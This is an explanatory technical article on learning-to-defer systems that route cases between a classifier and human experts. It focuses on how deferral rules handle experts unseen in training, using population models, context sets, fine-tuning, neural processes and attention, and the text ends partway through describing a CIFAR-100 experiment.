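# Deferral rules for experts not seen in training

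## What is learning to defer, and why does a new expert break it?

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system jointly learns to answer cases and to decide which ones to pass to an outside expert. The expert may be a radiologist, a content moderator or a larger and more expensive AI model. Online platforms run a simple version of this, as Mozannar and Sontag note in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). An algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest.

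Learning to defer grew out of work, going back to the 1950s, on classifiers that may abstain. Much of that work assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention, so the classifier needs no information about whoever handles the cases it passes on. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues took into account the mistakes of the particular expert who receives the case, and most later research does the same. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) argue in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* that a fixed penalty is a poor substitute for those mistakes because it ignores how good the expert is. But a system that accounts for an expert's quality is tied to that expert, which causes problems when a new one arrives.

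### The rule for one expert

A deferral system has two parts. The classifier takes a case, say a photograph of a skin lesion, and predicts one of K labels. The rejector takes the same case and outputs 0 if the classifier should answer and 1 if the expert should. Write x for the case, y for its true label, h(x) for the classifier's prediction, m for the expert's answer and r(x) for the rejector's output. The system loss is then the chance that whoever ends up answering is wrong:

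$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}+r(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\big]$$

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so only one party's error counts on any case.

Mozannar and Sontag prove what the best possible classifier and rejector look like. The classifier should name the most probable label, whoever the expert is. The rejector should defer when

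$$a(x)\;\ge\;\max_k\,\eta_k(x)$$

where a(x) is the expert's chance of being right on the case and η_k(x) is the probability that the true label is k. In words: defer when the expert's chance of being right is at least the classifier's top class probability.

Suppose a lesion has a 0.62 probability of being melanoma, 0.28 of being a harmless mole and 0.10 of being something else. A classifier that answers "melanoma" will be wrong on 38% of lesions like this one. A dermatologist who is right on 75% of them will be wrong on 25%, so the case should go to the dermatologist. If the dermatologist were right on only 55%, the classifier should keep it. Only the expert's accuracy on lesions of this kind matters, so someone with mediocre overall accuracy should still get the case if they are strong on these. The expert can beat even the best possible classifier, because they may have information that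 the system lacks, for instance from examining the patient. If each consultation has a cost, the expert has to beat the classifier by at least that much.

### How a system learns the rule

In practice nobody knows a(x) or η_k(x), so the system has to learn from past cases that come with the true label and the expert's answer. The system loss is hard to train on directly because it jumps between 0 and 1 and so provides no useful gradient. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, and require it to be *consistent*, meaning that whatever minimises the surrogate also gives the optimal rule.

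Mozannar and Sontag found the first consistent surrogate for problems with more than two labels. They treat deferral as one extra label. The network produces K + 1 scores, one per label and one for deferral (written ⊥), and the softmax function turns these into positive shares q that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. The loss on a training case is

$$-\log q_y\;-\;\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\log q_\perp$$

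The first term rewards a large share for the true label. The second rewards a large share for deferral, but only on cases the expert got right. Because the shares add up to one, the two terms compete on those cases. On cases the expert got wrong, only the first term applies, and raising the true label's share lowers the deferral share.

It's possible to work out exactly where that competition settles. Average the loss over many cases that look like x. Label k turns up with frequency η_k and the expert is right with frequency a, so the average is

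$$-\sum_k \eta_k \log q_k\;-\;a\,\log q_\perp$$

The weights in this sum add up to 1 + a, and a sum of this form is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights:

$$q_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+a},\qquad q_\perp=\frac{a}{1+a}$$

Every share has the same denominator, so on any given case the deferral share is proportional to the expert's chance of being right, just as each label's share is proportional to that label's probability. Picking the largest share therefore reproduces the optimal rule. For the lesion above, with the dermatologist who is 75% accurate, the shares are 0.35, 0.16 and 0.06 for the three labels and 0.43 for deferral, so the system defers.

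The rejector's only input is x, which does not include the expert's identity. Any information the system has about the dermatologist is in the network's weights, which were trained on the dermatologist's past answers.

### One output per expert

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extends the softmax loss to J experts by giving each a separate deferral output, for K + J outputs in total. The loss rewards expert j's output on every training case that expert j got right. The optimal rule is nearly the same as for a single expert. It defers to the expert most likely to be right, unless the classifier is more likely to be right. Mao and colleagues generalised the construction to other losses and to experts with different costs, again with one additional label for each "pre-defined" expert.

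This is still the standard design. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) calls it "very well established" and then criticises it at length. The paper's replacement separates the classifier's outputs from the experts' but still keeps one output for each expert.

Some of the criticism applies even to a pool that never changes. At the minimum of the loss, expert j's share is

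$$q_{\perp j}=\frac{a_j}{1+a_1+\dots+a_J}$$

so every additional expert enlarges the denominator and shrinks everything else. With three dermatologists who are each right 75% of the time, melanoma's share drops from 0.35 to 0.19, and its lead over "harmless mole" drops from 0.19 to 0.10. The ranking is still correct, but it's harder to learn from finite data. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, measured the damage on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with simulated experts who each specialised in different dog breeds. Going from 4 experts to 20 raised the system's error from 42.74% to 48.00%, although the larger pool knew strictly more. With real annotators on a dataset called Chaoyang, going from 2 to 8 raised it from 1.32% to 3.35%. Their remedy rewards only one correct expert per training case, and it held the error at 41.32% with 20 dog experts.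 Montreuil and colleagues object that it pushes down the scores of the other correct experts, which can bury a rare specialist.

When a new expert joins, the model has no output for them, so the system cannot send them any cases. Adding an output means adding weights, which need the new expert's answers to train on. When an expert leaves, their output still produces scores, and whenever its score is the highest, the system assigns the case to someone who is no longer there.

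An expert's departure is fairly easy to handle. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) restricts each choice to the experts available at that moment and ignores the other outputs. All the shares on a case have the same denominator, so removing one doesn't change the order of the others, at least in a perfectly trained system. Adding an expert is harder because each expert in this scheme has their own row of weights, and a newcomer's row is untrained.

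### What happens when someone takes over a colleague's output

Letting a new expert inherit a departed colleague's output can make the system less accurate than its classifier alone. Suppose a dermatologist is right on 90% of melanoma images, while the classifier is right on 75% of them and gives its answer a probability of 0.75. The deferral share is 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, against 0.39 for the top label, so the system defers. If the dermatologist's replacement is right on only 50% of these images, the system still defers, because the shares depend on the images and the weights, and neither has changed. Out of 100 such images, the first dermatologist would have got 10 wrong. With the replacement, the system gets 50 wrong, twice as many as the 25 its classifier would get wrong alone.

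The reverse swap also does harm. If the old dermatologist was right 50% of the time and the new one is right 90% of the time, the system keeps every image and makes 25 mistakes when it could have made 10. This failure is probably harder to spot, since the new dermatologist never receives the cases that would reveal it.

In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) produced both errors in a small simulation. It had three experts, who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and a cluster of cases on which the classifier could do no better than chance. A fixed rule fitted to the experts' average deferred too often to the worst expert and too rarely to the best.

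A new expert can also cause a less obvious problem with the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and rejector together so that the classifier can concentrate on whatever the expert is bad at. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier is too simple to handle both. The classifier should therefore learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. But if a replacement expert is weak on the larger group, neither the classifier nor the expert can handle it, and correcting the rejector alone won't help. This toy example doesn't show how much the problem matters for today's large networks. Mozannar and Sontag expect the gains from this division of labour to be largest when data or model capacity is limited.

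The safe response is to retrain, but that takes a lot of the expert's time. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, ran several standard multi-expert methods on HAM10000, a set of 10,000 images of skin lesions. Training took about 10 to 22 minutes, but the methods needed 8,000 labelled images from every expert, which would take a dermatologist about 67 hours at 30 seconds an image. On CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for small photographs of everyday objects, they needed 50,000. Nobody in the experiment did this much labelling. The skin experts were synthetic, and the real CIFAR-10H annotators had labelled only 200 images each, so Bary and colleagues generated the training answers from the annotators' recorded patterns of error. Some variants need fewer answers per expert, as Dang and colleagues acknowledge, but a hospital that had to collect even a tenth as many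 for every new hire would have reason to look for an alternative to retraining.

### Three kinds of change

How hard the problem is depends on who the new expert is, or whether there is a new expert at all.

The mildest case is a newcomer who resembles the experts in the training data. Tailor and colleagues give the example of a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital who fills in during a staff shortage. The system has no record of this person's decisions, but radiologists have similar training and certification, so what it learned from the others should carry over to some extent. Tailor and colleagues formalise this by treating all the experts as draws from one population. The optimal rule then uses the chance that this particular expert is right.

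A newcomer may also have strengths that the training experts lacked. For example, a system might learn from dermatologists who are good at common moles but poor at rare cancers, then be used with one who is good at rare cancers but poor at common moles. What it learned from the earlier experts can mislead it about when to defer to the new one. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (2026) reports that existing methods for handling newcomers can perform poorly in this situation, and attributes this to rules that become tied to particular classes.

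Familiar experts can also change. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop setting. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine CIFAR-10H annotators who had passed the dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. When experts change like this, the optimal rule has to use each expert's chance of being correct on a given case at a given time. The deferral model does have an output for such an expert, but that output is based on an outdated record.

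These cases overlap a little. Tailor and colleagues list a radiologist in mental decline alongside the stand-in and the new hire, whereas Mou and colleagues treat drift in a known expert as a separate problem. The second view seems more useful in practice, because a hospital can sample a new hire's work once, on arrival, but a sample of a drifting expert's work from 8 a.m. may be out of date by noon.

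For a new expert, that sample is usually a context set, which is a small set of cases with the true label and the expert's answer for each. Tailor and colleagues suggest that a radiologist could supply one by diagnosing a few past cases as a warm-up before a shift.

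## What should the rule know about an expert it has never met?

A context set is useful only if it contains what the deferral rule needs. Tailor and colleagues work out what that is by keeping the standard set-up but treating the expert as a random quantity, like the case and its label, instead of a fixed part of the system.

### Experts as draws from a population

Their model has two steps. An expert e comes on duty, as a random draw from a population. The expert then gives an answer m, with probabilities that depend on the case x, the true label y and the expert:

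$$e\sim P(e),\qquad m\sim P(m\mid x,y,e)$$

An expert's answer can depend on the true label even though the expert doesn't know it. Among lesions whose photographs look the same, a dermatologist who has examined the patient will say "melanoma" more often for real melanomas. The population of experts is unlimited, so every draw can bring in someone new.

The rejector now takes two inputs, the case and the expert. It still outputs 0 or 1, because only one expert is on duty at a time. The system loss has the same form as before, except that the average also runs over experts:

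$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y,m,e}\big[(1-r(x,e))\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}+r(x,e)\,\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\big]$$

Since r can take a separate value for every pair of case and expert, minimising the average means making the better choice for each pair. If the classifier answers with label k, it is wrong with probability 1 − η_k(x), which is smallest for the most probable label. If the expert answers, the chance of an error is 1 − a(x,e), where

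$$a(x,e)=\sum_k \eta_k(x)\,P(m=k\mid x,\,y=k,\,e)$$

is this expert's chance of being right on this case. The system should therefore defer when

$$a(x,e)\;\ge\;\max_k\,\eta_k(x)$$

The only change from the single-expert rule is that a(x,e) replaces a(x). The classifier's side stays the same because the model assumes the roster carries no information about the patient. This assumption could fail in practice if, for example, a hospital books its hardest cases on the days when its best consultant works, because the label probabilities would then also depend on who is on duty.

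The classifier gave the earlier lesion probabilities of 0.62 for melanoma, 0.28 for a harmless mole and 0.10 for something else. Suppose dermatologist A is right on 90% of melanomas, 50% of harmless moles and 40% of the rest, whatever the photograph looks like. Then A's chance of being right here is 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.4, or about 0.74. This is higher than the classifier's 0.62, so the system should defer. Dermatologist B is right on 50% of melanomas, 90% of harmless moles and 40% of the rest, which gives 0.60, so the classifier should keep the case if B is the expert. But in a clinic where 80% of lesions are harmless moles, 10% are melanomas and 10% are something else, B is right on 81% of all lesions and A on only 53%. If the system had only these overall accuracies, it would choose B over A for this lesion, even though A is more likely to be right.

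### Training on many experts at once

To train such a rejector, each expert needs a representation, a list of numbers ψ_e that the network can take as input. The network computes its K label scores from the case alone. It computes a single deferral score from the case and ψ_e together. The softmax then turns these K + 1 scores into shares, separately for each expert. For a training case that E experts have answered, the loss is

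$$\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Big[-\log q_y(x,\psi_e)\;-\;\mathbf{1}\{m_e=y\}\,\log q_\perp(x,\psi_e)\Big]$$

This is the single-expert loss, added up over experts. If ψ_e identifies the expert, the same argument as before gives the shares at the minimum:

$$q_k=\frac{\eta_k(x)}{1+a(x,e)},\qquad q_\perp=\frac{a(x,e)}{1+a(x,e)}$$

(Tailor and colleagues print the denominators as 1 − a in their appendix. This must be a slip, since the shares would then add up to more than one, but it doesn't affect the ranking.)

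The same label scores can serve every expert. If label k's score is log η_k(x) and the deferral score is log a(x,e), the softmax gives the right shares for any expert. On the lesion above, deferral's share is 0.42 and melanoma's is 0.36 with dermatologist A, compared with 0.38 and 0.39 with B. Only the deferral score has to change with the expert, so only that score needs the expert's representation.

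This design avoids some of the problems with giving each expert a separate output. The network has K + 1 outputs however many experts there are, and each softmax includes only one expert, so adding experts doesn't shrink each one's share of the probability. Two training cases can also have answers from entirely different experts, which is closer to what a hospital's files would contain.

Tailor and colleagues prove that the loss is consistent if the network can represent any function. Montreuil and colleagues stress that consistency concerns only the minimum of a loss, not how training on finite data behaves. They calculate that with one output per expert, a case that six of eight experts get right carries seven times its normal weight in training. The weights vary less under the population loss, where each expert contributes two terms if it is right and one if it is wrong. The same case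 then has a weight of 14, compared with 8 for a case that all eight get wrong.

The proof also gives little indication of how many training experts are enough. Its sum runs over those experts and holds each one's representation fixed. To handle a new expert, the network has to generalise to a representation that may not have appeared in training, and each training expert provides only one example of how to do that. Tailor and colleagues train on ten experts in their image experiments. Collecting more images from the same ten would describe those experts more accurately, but it would add no information about how skill varies across the population.

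A poor representation also limits the rule. If two experts have the same ψ, the network must give them the same deferral score on every case, and minimizing the loss replaces a(x,e) with their average accuracy. If dermatologists A and B had the same ψ, the system would treat both as 67% accurate on the lesion and defer to both. Consistency therefore guarantees only the best rule for a given representation, which may be much worse than the best rule for a given expert.

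### The average expert

If the representation is blank, every expert looks the same and the system can only use the population's average chance of being right:

$$\bar a(x)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[a(x,e)\big]$$

The best rule is then to defer when this average is at least the classifier's top class probability. Training uses the single-expert loss, but replaces the 0 or 1 for whether the expert was right with the fraction of experts who got the case right. Tailor and colleagues use this average-expert system as their main baseline, which is sensible because no rule can do better with a new expert about whom nothing is known.

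Their simulation shows what the average leaves out. It uses experts who are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. The cases are points in a plane, grouped in three clusters, and each point belongs to one of two classes. Two clusters each contain a single class and are easy to classify. The third is an even mix of both classes, so the classifier is right on 50% of it. Each expert's accuracy is the same in every cluster.

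On the mixed cluster, the average expert is right (1 + 80 + 95)/3 = 58.7% of the time. This is higher than the model's 50%, so the ideal average-expert rule defers the whole cluster to whoever is on duty and scores 58.7%. A rule that considers which expert is on duty keeps the cluster when it is the worst expert and defers it otherwise, which scores (50 + 80 + 95)/3 = 75%.

The regions that Tailor and colleagues plot match the second calculation better than the first. Their adaptive system correctly never defers to the 1% expert and defers the whole mixed cluster to the 95% expert. The average-expert system has one fixed boundary, and Nalisnick's talk slides, *Learning to Defer to One, Multiple, or a Population of Expert(s)*, mark both of its errors on the plot. An ideal average-expert rule would make only one of these errors, deferring too often to the worst expert. It would still send the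 best expert the whole mixed cluster. The trained average-expert system is therefore somewhat worse than the ideal rule, and part of its shortfall comes from how it was fitted. A likely cause is the linear classifier, whose confidence grows steadily with distance from its boundary. It is probably far too confident on some points in the mixed cluster, so the system classifies those points itself instead of deferring to an average expert at 58.7%.

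The simulation is an easy test in other ways. Tailor and colleagues describe no fourth expert, so the system only has to tell apart three experts it trained on. Each context set has 60 cases, more than enough to separate someone who is right 1% of the time from someone who is right 95%. The worst expert is also odd, because a person who is wrong 99% of the time on a two-way question is very informative. A system could reverse that person's answers, but a deferral system passes them on unchanged.

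That odd expert accounts for the entire gain. The other two should receive the mixed cluster under either rule, so the difference between 58.7% and 75% comes from keeping cases away from the worst expert. If that expert were right 40% of the time, always deferring would score 71.7% and the gain would fall to 3.3 points. At 50% or above it would be zero. In general, writing c for the classifier's top class probability on a case, the gain from knowing the expert is

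$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[\max\{a(x,e),\,c\}\big]\;-\;\max\{\bar a(x),\,c\}$$

This is never negative, and it is zero whenever all the experts are on the same side of c. As experts become alike, each a(x,e) approaches the average, fewer cases have experts on both sides, and the two rules end up making the same decisions. In their image experiments, Tailor and colleagues found that the advantage of adapting narrowed as they raised the overlap probability from 0.1 to 0.95. But even very different experts can call for the same decision. If the classifier is 50% sure, the case should go to the expert whether that expert is 80% or 95% likely to be right.

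A description therefore doesn't have to identify the expert exactly. It has to separate the experts who beat the classifier on a case from those who don't. The same simulation can show how much a partial description is worth, if the system uses each group's average accuracy:

| What the description reveals | Ideal accuracy on the mixed cluster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.7% |
| Only whether this is the 80% expert | 60% |
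| Only whether this is the 95% expert | 65% |
| Only whether this is the 1% expert | 75% |
| Exactly which expert this is | 75% |

One yes-or-no fact is worth the full 16.3 points if it's the right fact, and another is worth 1.3.

### When is there one population?

All of this assumes that the experts seen in training and those met later come from the same fixed population. That is reasonable for a stand-in who learned in the same programme, holds the same certification and reads the same kind of scans. The assumption is weaker for staff at a hospital who learned the job differently, even if their qualifications are equivalent.

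A mammography study gives a rough idea of how much an expert's background can matter. In *Reading High Breast Density Mammograms*, Li, Tavakoli Taba and colleagues (2020) gave the same 60 examinations, 20 of them with cancer, to 12 radiologists from Hong Kong and Guangdong and 13 from Australia, all certified in their own countries. They scored each reader by AUC, roughly the chance that the reader rates a cancer case as more suspicious than a healthy one. The two groups did not differ significantly overall. Among readers with less than ten years' experience, however, the median AUC was 0.76 in the Chinese group and 0.83 in the Australian one. Among readers with ten years or more, it was 0.74 in both.

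Li and colleagues suggest that fellowship training and work in Australia's national screening programme, which dates from 1991, explain the stronger results of the younger Australians. China had no equivalent programme. The evidence is thin, because the less experienced groups had only eight and six readers, and the Australians had signed up for a workshop at a conference. The comparison was also one of 40 between subgroups, of which six reached significance, when about two would be expected to by chance.

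Still, the pattern shows how skill can differ between populations even when the recorded credentials are the same. If a rejector were trained on the Australian readers and given only "certified, under ten years' experience", it would learn to associate that description with the Australian level of skill, and in Shenzhen it would probably defer too often. Training on readers from both regions would help if the representation included region, but the system would have no data from which to learn the difference for a region missing from training.

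Experts' performance can also vary more within one group than within another. The gap between the best and worst AUC was 0.39 among the eight less experienced Chinese readers and 0.10 among the six Australians. A rule that assumes an average expert might do well enough for the Australians, but its results for the Chinese group would depend much more on which reader was on duty.

*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* describes the case where a new expert's strengths differ from those of the training experts. In that case, the deferral score is an extrapolation, and the consistency proof gives no guarantee. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) also finds significant limitations in earlier methods for unseen experts.

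### A record of experience and qualifications

The simplest representation of an expert is a row in a staff database. Tailor and colleagues suggest that for a radiologist the row could list years in practice, certifications, training and the quality of past diagnoses. A hospital already has most of this on file, so it is available before a new doctor's first shift and takes none of the doctor's time.

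The record's weakness is that its entries may have little to do with a(x,e). In the mammography comparison, all 25 readers had the same certification, so it couldn't distinguish them. Among the Australians, the less experienced readers had the higher median, 0.83 against 0.74. A rejector trained on those 13 people could learn to defer less to more experienced radiologists. Among readers under 40, Li and colleagues found no relationship between years of reading mammograms and performance. They did find a strong association between fellowship training and the share of lesions a reader located correctly. Someone designing the record without knowing this might well include years of experience and omit fellowship training.

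A study of a related question had a similar result. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* examines which of 140 radiologists benefited from an AI system's help in diagnosing chest X-rays. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited. This is only indirect evidence about deferral, because benefiting from assistance is different from being accurate without it. But these predictors are the sort of information that a staff record contains, and the sample is several times larger than the mammography study's.

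Past diagnostic quality is the most promising entry because it measures performance directly. But a rule that uses a single overall figure can choose the wrong expert. In the earlier example, dermatologist B had far higher overall accuracy than dermatologist A, but A was the better choice for the lesion in question. Separate figures for each class would fix that example but would still miss differences within a class, for example when a dermatologist recognises melanoma easily on pale skin but poorly on dark skin. They also require the expert's recorded answers on cases with known labels, so the record would no longer be just a list of qualifications.

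And a staff record changes too slowly to reflect a decline within a single morning, like the one that Mou and colleagues cite.

Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that choosing good features by hand takes knowledge of the field. When that knowledge isn't available, they give the network the context set itself and let it learn which aspects of an expert's past answers matter.

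## How can a few recorded decisions describe an expert?

Fifty recorded answers are far too few to train a rejector from scratch, so it has to learn mostly from other experts. Tailor and colleagues use meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. Here, each task is deciding when to defer to one particular expert, and the examples are that expert's context set. They call the approach learning to defer to a population (L2D-Pop) and built two versions. One adjusts the weights of an average-expert system each time a new expert arrives. The other keeps the weights fixed and gives the network the context set as an extra input.

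### Fine-tuning an average-expert system

The fine-tuning version starts from a system trained on the average expert. When a new expert supplies a context set, a few steps of gradient descent on the ordinary deferral loss adapt the system to that person. Tailor and colleagues update only the last layer, which turns an image's features (the numbers that earlier layers compute from it) into the K label scores and the deferral score. They chose the number of steps, between 1 and 20, by trying several values on validation data.

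Differentiating the loss shows that a single gradient step on a context case raises the deferral score in proportion to 1 − 2q_⊥ if the expert got the case right, and lowers it in proportion to q_⊥ if not, where q_⊥ is the deferral share on that case. Suppose the share starts at 0.40, the right value for an average expert with 67% accuracy. Each right answer then raises the score in proportion to 0.2 and each wrong answer lowers it in proportion to 0.4, so the changes cancel when two-thirds of the answers are right. The score therefore rises for a newcomer who does better than the average expert and falls for one who does worse.

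Because only the last layer changes, a push on one context case also moves the deferral score on every other case. Write φ(x) for the features of case x, and δ_b for the push from context case b, counted as positive if it is upward. Leaving aside any constant term in the layer, the change on a new case is

$$\Delta g_\perp(x)\;\propto\;\sum_b \delta_b\,\varphi(x_b)\cdot\varphi(x)$$

The product φ(x_b)·φ(x) is large when the two images share many features. A right answer on a melanoma therefore raises the deferral score most on lesions that look like it, which is what the system should do for a melanoma specialist. But in most image networks of this kind, the features are never negative, so the product isn't either, and each right answer raises the score at least slightly on almost every image. This probably makes it easier for a few steps of fine-tuning to pick up an expert's overall accuracy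 than a narrow speciality.

It's also hard to know when to stop training. After too few steps, the system still treats the expert much like the average one, and after too many, it overfits to chance patterns in the 50 answers. Because the label scores come from the same layer, every step also slightly retrains the classifier on the context cases.

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) tries to improve fine-tuning by finding starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent lead to a good rejector for any expert in the population. For each training expert, it copies the rejector's weights and fine-tunes the copy for a few steps on that expert's context set. It then measures how well the copy does on other cases and uses the result to update the original weights.

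Tailor and colleagues found that MAML made it hard to balance the classifier against the rejector, and left it out of their main comparison. One difficulty was that their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using the average and spread of a group of cases. The original version of MAML takes those statistics from whatever group it is processing, even at test time, but a deferral system may receive cases one at a time. They therefore replaced batch normalisation in all the methods they were comparing, which lowered the classifier's accuracy. Training on traffic signs was also unstable when the overlap probability was above 0.4, so they had to tune it again.

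In that comparison, MAML was consistently better than plain fine-tuning at choosing cases the expert would get right. Its overall accuracy was also higher, but mostly because its classifier was better. The main experiments adjust the weights only by plain fine-tuning, so they probably understate what this approach can achieve.

### Encoding the context set in one pass

The other version of L2D-Pop uses a neural process, a type of network that takes a whole data set as input. Its weights stay fixed after training. For each context case, the network does the following:

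1. It computes the image's features with the same layers that the classifier uses.
2. It converts the true label and the expert's answer into a list of 128 numbers each.
3. It joins the three lists and passes them through several more layers, which produce an embedding of 128 numbers for the case.

The network then averages the embeddings. Writing γ for the three steps above and B for the number of cases in the context set, the expert representation is

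$$\psi_e=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\gamma(x_b,y_b,m_b)$$

The rejector takes this average and the features of the current case and outputs the deferral score. Training uses the population loss, with context sets drawn from the training experts' answers, so the network learns an embedding useful for deferral.

Averaging suits this job because a context set has no natural order and a sum doesn't depend on order. Shuffling a doctor's warm-up cases therefore can't change the decision. Dividing the sum by B keeps the representation on the same scale whether there are 20 cases or 200.

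But averaging discards the number of recorded cases. If every case appears twice, the average is the same, so no rejector that relies on it can distinguish the two sets. A dermatologist who was right on five near-identical melanomas gets almost the same representation as one who was right on fifty, although the second record is much stronger evidence. A network trained with a fixed context size of 50 cases can learn how much weight to give an average of 50, but it will presumably give an average of five the same weight. The competence profiles in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* avoid this by storing an uncertainty with each estimated accuracy.

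An average can also blur differences between cases. Consider a dermatologist with this context set:

| Past case | True label | Answer | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on pale skin | melanoma | melanoma | 1 |
| 2, on dark skin | melanoma | harmless mole | 0 |
| 3, on pale skin | harmless mole | harmless mole | 1 |
| 4, on dark skin | harmless mole | melanoma | 0 |

If the embedding used only the last column, the average would be (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4, or 0.5. Recording the two classes separately wouldn't help, since the dermatologist is right on half of each. If the classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.62, a system that treats 0.5 as the dermatologist's chance of being right keeps every such lesion instead of deferring, including those on pale skin, where this dermatologist has made no mistakes.

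The real embedding has 128 numbers, and the network can use one of them for "pale skin and right". So averaging doesn't have to lose this distinction, but the network has to learn to encode it during training, before the case to be decided is available. Results by class fit easily because they need only two numbers per class, one for the share of context cases that belong to the class and that the expert got right, and one for the share that the expert got wrong. Ten classes would take up 20 of the 128 numbers, but finer distinctions soon use up the rest.

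### Weighting past cases by their similarity to the present one

Cross-attention waits until the present case arrives before deciding which parts of the record matter. The network gives each context case a similarity score s(x, x_b), learned during training, and uses the softmax function to turn these scores into weights:

$$w_b(x)=\frac{e^{s(x,x_b)}}{\sum_{c}e^{s(x,x_c)}},\qquad \psi_e(x)=\sum_b w_b(x)\,\gamma(x_b,y_b,m_b)$$

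The expert representation now depends on x, so one dermatologist has a different representation for each lesion.

If a new lesion on pale skin looks like melanoma, cases 1 to 4 might have similarity scores of 3, 1, 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.64, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.03. The weighted average of the last column is then 0.64 + 0.24, or 0.88. This is above the classifier's 0.62, so the system defers. For a similar lesion on dark skin, the scores might be 1, 3, 0 and 2. The weighted average is then 0.12, so the system leaves the case to the classifier. The plain average is 0.5 for both lesions.

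Attention makes the decision depend on fewer cases. With those weights, the figure for the pale-skin lesion is about as reliable as a plain average of two cases. If the dermatologist had made a careless mistake on case 1, the weighted figure would have dropped from 0.88 to 0.24, and the plain average from 0.5 to 0.25. The weighted figure also still doesn't reflect how many cases were recorded, because duplicating the whole context set halves every weight and leaves the sum unchanged.

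The full version in L2D-Pop has eight sets of attention weights, so it can compare cases in several ways at once. An earlier attention step lets the context cases' embeddings influence one another.

### The 2024 experiments

Tailor and colleagues compared fine-tuning and the plain neural process with an average-expert system on three image data sets. These were CIFAR-10 (ten classes of everyday objects), a set of traffic signs (43 classes), and HAM10000 (seven classes of skin lesions). Context sets had 50 cases for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and 140 for HAM10000.

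All the experts were simulated. Each was always right on one class, or on five for traffic signs. On the other classes, the expert was right with the overlap probability p and otherwise guessed at random. The README that Tailor, Patra and colleagues released with their code lists six settings of p, from 0.1 for specialists to 0.95 for nearly identical experts. Ten experts supplied the training answers. For testing, five new experts replaced five of these, and the program picked one of the resulting ten at random for each test case.

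With specialised experts, both versions of L2D-Pop were better than the average-expert system at deferring cases that the expert then got right, which raised overall accuracy. The neural process version improved more than the fine-tuning version, though the advantage of both shrank as the experts became more alike. A different surrogate loss, which trains each score as its own yes-or-no question, gave similar results, except that the better deferrals did not raise overall accuracy in one CIFAR-10 setting.

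The results were less favourable when Tailor and colleagues capped the share of cases that the system could defer. Fine-tuning remained competitive with the average-expert system, but on traffic signs and HAM10000 the neural process was competitive only for the most specialised experts. This difference matters to a hospital choosing between the two methods if its specialists have time for only a few referrals.

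For accuracies by method there is a later comparison by Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*. It isn't a replication. Their simulated experts were stronger, always right on eight of ten classes (34 of 43 for traffic signs) and always wrong on the others. They deliberately used a small, fallible classifier, and a model generated most of the expert answers used in training from about 100 real ones per expert. Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothing, took the place of the skin lesions. The system's accuracy was as follows:

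| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90.4% | 76.3% | 74.8% |
| Average expert | 91.8% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.5% | 85.8% | 91.6% |
| Neural process | 93.2% | 89.1% | 92.9% |
| Neural process with attention | 93.1% | 88.8% | 92.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from deferring at all. On CIFAR-10, the average-expert system is 9.5 points better than the classifier, and the neural process adds another 3.3 by accounting for which expert is available. Fine-tuning adds nothing on CIFAR-10 but gains 1.4 points on traffic signs. Attention makes no real difference, as expected when an expert's skill depends only on the class.

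Ramgolam and colleagues also varied the strength of the experts on CIFAR-10. When each expert was right on only two of the ten classes, the average-expert system scored 11.8 points below the classifier working alone, fine-tuning 12.3 points below, the neural process with attention 3.6 and the plain neural process 0.9. When each expert was right on five classes, the neural processes scored 4 to 5 points above the classifier, while the average-expert system and fine-tuning still scored about 4 points below it.

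An ideal average-expert rule would never do worse than the classifier, because it could keep every case. So when the experts are weak, most of the neural process's lead comes from avoiding bad deferrals that a well-trained average-expert system would also have avoided. Even perfect deferral could have gained only about 4.7 points over the classifier alone here, since these experts are right on a fifth of all pictures and the classifier is wrong on 23.7%. The comparison is still useful for choosing between methods as they train in practice. But a wide gap between an adaptive method and this baseline doesn't by itself show that the method has learned much about the expert.

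### A test built for attention

Cross-attention should help when an expert's skill varies within a class. To test this, Tailor and colleagues merged the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader groups and had the system predict only the group. One of the data set's standard groups is large carnivores, which covers bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves.

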